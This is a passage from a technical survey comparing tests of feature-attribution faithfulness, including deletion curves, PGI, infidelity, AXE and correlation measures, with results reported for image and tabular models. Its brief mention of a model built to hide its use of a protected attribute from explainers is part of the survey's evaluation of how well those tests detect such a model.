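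The comparison assumes that adding noise to an explanation makes it worse. If a Grad-CAM map had not identified the pixels the network used, noise would not have made it much worse, and a test that ranked the versions differently might have been right. The objection to ROAR also partly applies to F-Fidelity, because the fine-tuned model isn't the original one, although it should be closer to it than a network trained from scratch. The experiments covered images, time series and text, but not ordinary tables.

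### Explainers that resemble the test

A test that alters inputs may favour explainers that alter them in the same way. Yeh and colleagues show that, for infidelity, the choice of alterations determines which explanation scores best. If the tester changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the best explanation is the gradient. If the tester sets one feature at a time to 0, the best is occlusion, which scores each feature by making that same change. With a particular way of drawing random subsets of features, the best is the Shapley value.

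Rawal and colleagues make the same argument against PGI, because it tests LIME and SHAP on artificial inputs and the inputs those methods use to compute their scores are also artificial. The one-feature-at-a-time method that did best in the comparison by Pereira and colleagues had the same kind of advantage.

The advantage isn't guaranteed, as Jia and colleagues found with RISE. This explainer hides random parts of a picture 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the model confident. On the wafer maps, when deleted pixels were replaced with zeros, RISE had deletion areas of 0.091 to 0.130 (lower is better), far better than the other explainers. On photographs of manufactured products, it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks where both were tested, in one case scoring 0.886 against Grad-CAM's 0.413.

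A test's resemblance to an explainer is harmless if the user wants to know the effect of the alteration that both use. For example, someone who asks what would happen if a column took its average value should prefer an explainer that measures this. But it is a mistake to present the test's result as a neutral ranking of explainers.

### Errors the tests find in images and tables

On images, removal tests can expose a map that hardly depends on the picture. Jia and colleagues found that the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18 had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. When the map was laid over the wafer, the blob seemed to vary with the defect because the pattern underneath showed through. The deletion test revealed the problem. Grad-CAM's area under the deletion curve was 0.486, while RISE's was 0.091 on the same network with the same replacement (lower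 is better).

Maps that a viewer would prefer can also do poorly on these tests. On the product photographs, the vision transformer's attention maps overlapped most with the real defects (0.244, compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks), so an engineer would probably have chosen them as the best. But they had the worst deletion area, 0.770. Part of the difference in deletion area may come from the networks, because some keep their predictions longer than others as pixels disappear.

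On tables, removal tests can show that a chart names the wrong column, but they are less reliable for models whose output jumps between two values. Rawal and colleagues use a model that returns 1 whenever x₁ is above 0 and ignores x₂. For an input with x₁ = 2, PGI is above zero only if the noise pushes x₁ below 0. This happens in about 0.003% of noisy copies if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, 2.3% if it is 1, and 16% if it is 2. With little noise, the test will probably find no difference between x₁ and x₂, even though only x₁ affects the output. Adding more noise means testing the model on rows that are less likely to occur.

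A model can be built to exploit this reliance on unlikely rows. Rawal and colleagues used lending and criminal-justice data to recreate a known attack, in which a model decides real cases by a protected attribute such as race or sex but switches to a harmless column when it detects an artificial row. They compared charts that put the protected attribute first, which were correct for real cases, with charts that put the harmless column first. PGI did not rate the correct charts as better in 3 of 10 comparisons, and PGU did not in 7 of 10. For one model trained on the COMPAS reoffending records, the average PGI was 0.006 for the correct charts and 0.035 for the incorrect ones. The test accurately measured the model's response to the altered rows, but those rows did not describe real defendants, so Rawal and colleagues propose a test that uses only real rows.

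## Tests that use only real data, and how far tests agree

Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a test that uses only unaltered rows. It measures how well the model's output for a row can be predicted from other rows, using the columns the explanation ranks highest. The test works on models that sort rows into two classes, such as approve and refuse, and it doesn't require knowing the features' true contributions.

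### How AXE works

1. Run the model on every row and record its outputs. The true labels play no part.
2. For one row, take the n columns with the longest bars in its explanation, whatever their direction.
3. Using only those columns, find the k most similar rows.
4. Predict the row's output by a majority vote of those neighbours' outputs.
5. Repeat this for every row, each with its own top columns, and calculate the share of outputs recovered.

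A row must not count as its own neighbour, because every explanation would then get a perfect score at k = 1. A tester who doesn't want to choose n can repeat the procedure for every n and use the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose a lender's model ignores age and approves everyone who earns more than 40,000. It approves a 50-year-old applicant who earns 60,000. The table also contains six other people.

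| Person | Income | Age | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61,000 | 35 | Approve |
| B | 62,000 | 30 | Approve |
| C | 58,000 | 68 | Approve |
| D | 55,000 | 52 | Approve |
| E | 25,000 | 49 | Refuse |
| F | 20,000 | 51 | Refuse |

With n = 1 and k = 3, a chart that ranks income first leads to A, B and C, all approved, so the vote matches the applicant's approval. A chart that ranks age first leads to D, E and F, and two of them were refused, so the vote is wrong.

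Rawal and colleagues ran a larger version with four clusters of 5,000 points and a model that used only one of two columns. The chart that identified the right column scored about 1.0 and the other chart about 0.5, regardless of the number of neighbours.

An uninformative chart scores 0.5 only when the model's two outputs are equally common. If a model approves 90% of applicants, predictions of its outputs from an irrelevant column are correct about 82% of the time with one neighbour and nearly 90% with many. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is informative until the tester compares it with the score of random explanations.

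### Three principles and their cost

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE around three principles. Local contextualization means that the best explanation can differ from row to row, and model relativism means that it can differ from model to model. On-manifold evaluation means that an explanation's score must not depend on the model's behaviour on off-distribution inputs.

A test that compares every explanation with a linear model's coefficients breaks the first principle, because it uses the same answer for every applicant. It also breaks the second if it checks only the order of the columns, because an explanation then gets the same score for a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. Measuring a heatmap's overlap with a hand-drawn outline of an object breaks the second principle too, because the outline is the same for every classifier.

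The third principle rules out removal tests that use artificial inputs, but it also makes some differences between models undetectable. In the example with two identical temperature columns, a test that uses only real rows can't distinguish the model x₁ from the model 2x₁ − x₂, although a tester who could change one column would see the difference immediately.

### Results on tables

In one example, Rawal and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. Using the top four columns, they scored each explanation by the share of five neighbours that had the same prediction. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. SHAP and Integrated Gradients differ by only one neighbour, so a single patient isn't enough to tell which explainer is better.

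They also compared seven explainers, one of which returned random scores, on four tables of credit, income and criminal-justice data. The results were broadly similar with one, three, five or nine neighbours. The random explainer ranked particularly well on the removal tests PGI and PGU, which is a strong reason to doubt those tests on these tables.

AXE also gave lower scores to explanations that hid a model's use of a protected attribute (0.68 to 0.77) than to explanations that revealed it (0.95 to 1.00). These cases are the easiest kind for AXE because a single column determined the model's output on real rows.

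### Columns that predict the output without affecting it

AXE assumes that a good explanation names the columns that best predict the model's output. But a column can predict the output even if the model never uses it. With the two identical temperature columns, a chart that names the unused column gets the same score as one that names the used column.

An unfaithful chart can even score higher than a faithful one. Suppose a lender's model uses three yes-or-no columns (home ownership, steady job and savings) and approves anyone with at least two. Each answer is yes half the time, independently of the others. The table also includes another lender's rating, which the model ignores. The rating matches the model's decision 95% of the time, and the mismatches are random. With plenty of rows and neighbours, AXE would recover the following shares of the model's outputs.

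| Columns used | Faithful chart (home, job, savings, rating) | Unfaithful chart (rating, home, job, savings) |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 75% | 95% |
| Top two | 75% | 95% |
| Top three | 100% | 97.5% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 87.5% | 96.9% |

The unfaithful chart would help someone who only wanted to guess this lender's decisions. Rawal and colleagues have this use in mind, since they cite user studies in which explanations are meant to help people predict a model's output. But an applicant who followed the chart and improved her rating would still get the same decision. Like the Shapley values that account for links between columns, AXE measures how informative a column is, not whether the model used it.

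AXE can also miss columns that the model uses. If a model flags a payment when exactly one of two yes-or-no columns is yes, neither column alone predicts the output better than chance. Ranking one of them first therefore doesn't raise a chart's score until the test includes both. AXE uses only the lengths of the bars, so it can't detect reversed signs.

Rawal and colleagues object that an explainer can do well on removal tests just by optimising the quantity they measure. AXE shares this weakness. Suppose a table has 20 columns unrelated to the output, and the model approves half the applicants. Neighbours chosen by any one column recover a given output about half the time. An explainer could try all 20 and rank a successful one first. It would fail AXE's test for only about one applicant in a million, although the model used none of those columns.

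### Whether AXE could work on pixels

Rawal and colleagues limit AXE to tables. The main obstacle to using it on photographs is that a pixel, unlike a table column, doesn't mean the same thing in every example. If a heatmap highlights a cat's ear, the same pixels in other photographs may show sky or carpet, so the pictures with the most similar brightness at those positions may not contain an ear.

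The method makes more sense for aligned pictures, such as centred digits or wafer maps, where each position has a fairly stable meaning. Testers could also replace pixels with features that a network extracts, such as "fur" or "wheel", but they would then be testing an explanation of those features rather than a heatmap.

Correlation would still be a problem. In Colin and colleagues' experiment with pictures of birds and frogs, one network relied only on the caption. If every caption matched its animal, the animal's pixels would predict that network's output just as well as the caption did, so a heatmap that wrongly highlighted the animal could pass the test.

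AXE compares the same columns in every row, so it avoids one fault of retraining tests, where the pattern of removed values can reveal the class.

### Why measures disagree about the same explanation

Some disagreements arise because tests use different parts of an explanation. Faithfulness correlation is a measure by Bhatt and colleagues that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* sets out formally. The tester repeatedly picks a random set S of features, replaces them with baseline values and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of their scores:

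$$\mathrm{Corr}_S\Bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

For the loan example, replacing one column at a time gives a correlation of 1 for the true chart, 0.71 for the chart with the wrong order and −1 for the chart with reversed signs. The chart with the wrong sizes gets 0.998, so the correlation barely reflects an error that infidelity detects. Multiplying every bar in the true chart by ten would leave the correlation at 1 but make infidelity much worse, which is how both measures are designed to work.

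Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared PGI, ablation and bottleneck distance on one artificial and four real tables. They found little consensus among the measures' rankings of explainers. Ablation alters columns in order of their scores and tracks the model's performance. Bottleneck distance alters no data and measures how closely the overall pattern of one explainer's scores resembles the patterns from other explainers.

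They also made explanations worse on purpose, by taking the exact contributions in a logistic regression and shuffling a growing share of the explanations between rows. Only the ablation scores got steadily worse. Bottleneck distance hardly distinguished the versions until half the rows had the wrong explanation, and PGI did not change steadily in either direction.

PGI probably fails because, in a logistic regression, the effect of noise on the log-odds depends on a column's weight and not on its value in that row. An explanation borrowed from another row still tends to rank heavily weighted columns first, so PGI should change little. Barr and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with bottleneck distance. It favours explanations that resemble the others, so if most of the explainers in a comparison are bad, it will probably favour a bad one.

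Even a single measure can rank explanations differently when its settings change. For a network trained on a table of spam and ordinary emails, Barr and colleagues compared versions of Integrated Gradients with different baselines. A different version had the highest PGI once they altered more than 11 columns, and the top version changed again above 41. At one setting, random explanations scored higher than one of the real versions.

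### Many measures side by side

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, reported nine measures for 15 explainers on three collections of photographs and two networks. The table shows averages for five explainers. The last column gives the similarity between the map for the correct class and the map for another class chosen at random, where 1 means the maps are identical. The first three rows cover only one of the networks.

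| Explainer | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Pointing game | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.158 | 0.117 | −0.003 | 0.785 | 1.000 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.980 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.218 | 0.214 | −0.002 | 0.909 | 0.860 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
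| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

Deconvolution, an older relative of guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same map for every class, yet its highest score still fell on the object 78.5% of the time. Guided Grad-CAM had the best pointing-game result, but its faithfulness correlation was about zero. People who judged the maps by position would prefer both methods to ordinary Integrated Gradients, even though it had a slightly higher faithfulness correlation and separated classes much better.

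Thirteen versions of the explainers have averages for both networks. The rank correlations below compare the ranking of these versions by each measure with their ranking by deletion.

| Measure | Rank correlation with deletion |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.93 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 |
| Insertion | 0.78 |
| Pointing game | 0.66 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 0.08 |

Faithfulness estimate, which Pereira and colleagues used on tables, measures the correlation between features' scores and the changes in the output when the tester alters those features. Monotonicity correlation is similar, but it commonly uses how much the output varies under repeated alterations rather than how far it falls. The agreement among the first three measures is encouraging, but ten of the 13 versions are variants of Integrated Gradients. Averages over thousands of pictures can also hide disagreements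 about individual ones.

The same table suggests that some measures ignore signs. The signed and unsigned gradients got identical scores for faithfulness estimate (0.188) and monotonicity correlation (0.252), but their insertion scores were 0.244 and 0.346, respectively.

*DocXEval* (2026) found a similar pattern for models that read documents using both text and images. Faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate, sufficiency and two measures based on removal curves agreed strongly with one another. Monotonicity correlation was only weakly related to one of them, and infidelity was related to none. This may be partly because infidelity depends on the size of the scores, while the other measures largely do not.

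Strong agreement doesn't prove that the measures are right. Most of them alter inputs in similar ways, so they can share the same errors on off-distribution inputs. A measure can also give different rankings for different pictures. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) checks this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the measure ranks the explainers identically for every image, and 0 means its rankings are as inconsistent as random ones. If alpha is low, the explainer that does best on average may be a poor choice for a particular image.

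### Whether rankings carry over between tables and images

In *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, Naretto, Bodria and colleagues tested explainers on tables and images, but used different measures for each. On three tables with three models each, surrogate accuracy was 0.95 to 0.99 for LIME and 0.43 to 0.91 for SHAP. They also removed columns and correlated the effects with the explainers' scores. These correlations were 0.03 to 0.34 for LIME and 0.19 to 0.57 for SHAP, and SHAP's correlation was higher for eight of the nine models.

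The researchers used deletion and insertion on images and found no explainer statistically better than the rest. Results varied even between image datasets. A version of SHAP for deep networks had the best insertion score of 11 explainers on handwritten digits and the second-worst on ImageNet photographs. This version estimates Shapley values differently from the one used on tables, so comparing their results doesn't show that the type of data caused the difference.

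In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied the same ten measures to images, text and tables. The next table gives each explainer's average rank over those measures, where 1 is best, among 15 explainers for images and nine for tables. The ranges cover three networks.

| Explainer | Eye scans (of 15) | Photographs (of 15) | Health table (of 9) | Wholesale table (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
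| Integrated Gradients | 4.8–7.8 | 5.4–7.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Gradient | 11.0–13.2 | 10.6–11.1 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Occlusion | 6.5–8.5 | 8.9–10.9 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| LIME | 8.1–12.3 | 6.6–10.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.2–12.1 | 5.9–8.9 | 3.9 | 8.9 |

The gradient ranked near the bottom on images but near the middle on the wholesale table, where it beat Integrated Gradients. The health table gives almost no evidence about the order of the explainers, because the ranks there depend largely on differences in the third decimal place. All eight standard explainers had the same deletion score, 0.875, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients had identical scores on all ten measures.

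The settings also put some explainers at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples per explanation, too few to determine separate scores for an image's 196 patches. Kernel SHAP still came second of 15 for one network on the eye scans, but its average rank was 12.1 for another network on the same scans. A ranking that changes this much between networks is unlikely to carry over from images to tables.

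Guo and colleagues' own explainer had the best average rank on all the images and both tables. They had used the same ten measures to select its training examples, then trained it further on an objective based on four of them. This shows that an explainer can learn to do well on these measures, but not that theirs is more faithful by any other standard.

These benchmarks therefore don't justify choosing an explainer for tables because it did well on images, or vice versa. It is safer to test several explainers on the model being explained, using the kind of alteration or comparison that matches what the user wants to know.

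### What each test can find

Conflicting test results can help identify an error. A chart that scores well on AXE but badly on a removal test may highlight a column that predicts the output without affecting it. If a chart scores well on PGI but has a negative faithfulness correlation, its signs may be reversed.

| Test | What it needs | Errors it reveals | Errors it misses | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
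| White-box check | A model with a known structure | Wrong contributions, including their signs and sizes | Errors that cancel out within a joint effect | Tables, and very small images |
| Randomisation test | Weights to scramble, or retraining on shuffled labels | Scores that hardly depend on the model | Scores that depend on the model in the wrong way | Images; tables with many repetitions |
| Comparison between classes | A model with several classes | The same map for every class | Wrong scores that change with the class | Mainly images |
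| Planted feature | Altered training data and a new model | Failure to highlight a feature the model must use | Errors about weaker clues, or in the original model | Both |
| Deletion, insertion and PGI | Outputs for altered inputs | A wrong order of importance | Wrong sizes and, with PGI, reversed signs | Both, with realistic replacements |
| Faithfulness correlation | Outputs for altered inputs | Reversed signs and wrong relative scores | Scores that are all too large or too small by the same factor | Both |
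| Infidelity | Outputs for altered inputs | Wrong signs and sizes | Errors that the chosen alterations don't expose | Both |
| Remove and retrain | Training data and many new models | Top features that contain little information about the label | Which of several interchangeable features the model used | Mainly images |
| AXE | Real rows and the model's outputs for them | Top columns that don't predict the output | Unused but correlated columns, reversed signs and wrong sizes | Tables |
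| Overlap with an object | Marked objects | Scores in unexpected places | Maps that follow the object whatever the model does | Images |
| Forward simulation | People who predict the model's output | Explanations that don't help people predict | Whether the model, explainer or reader is at fault | Both |
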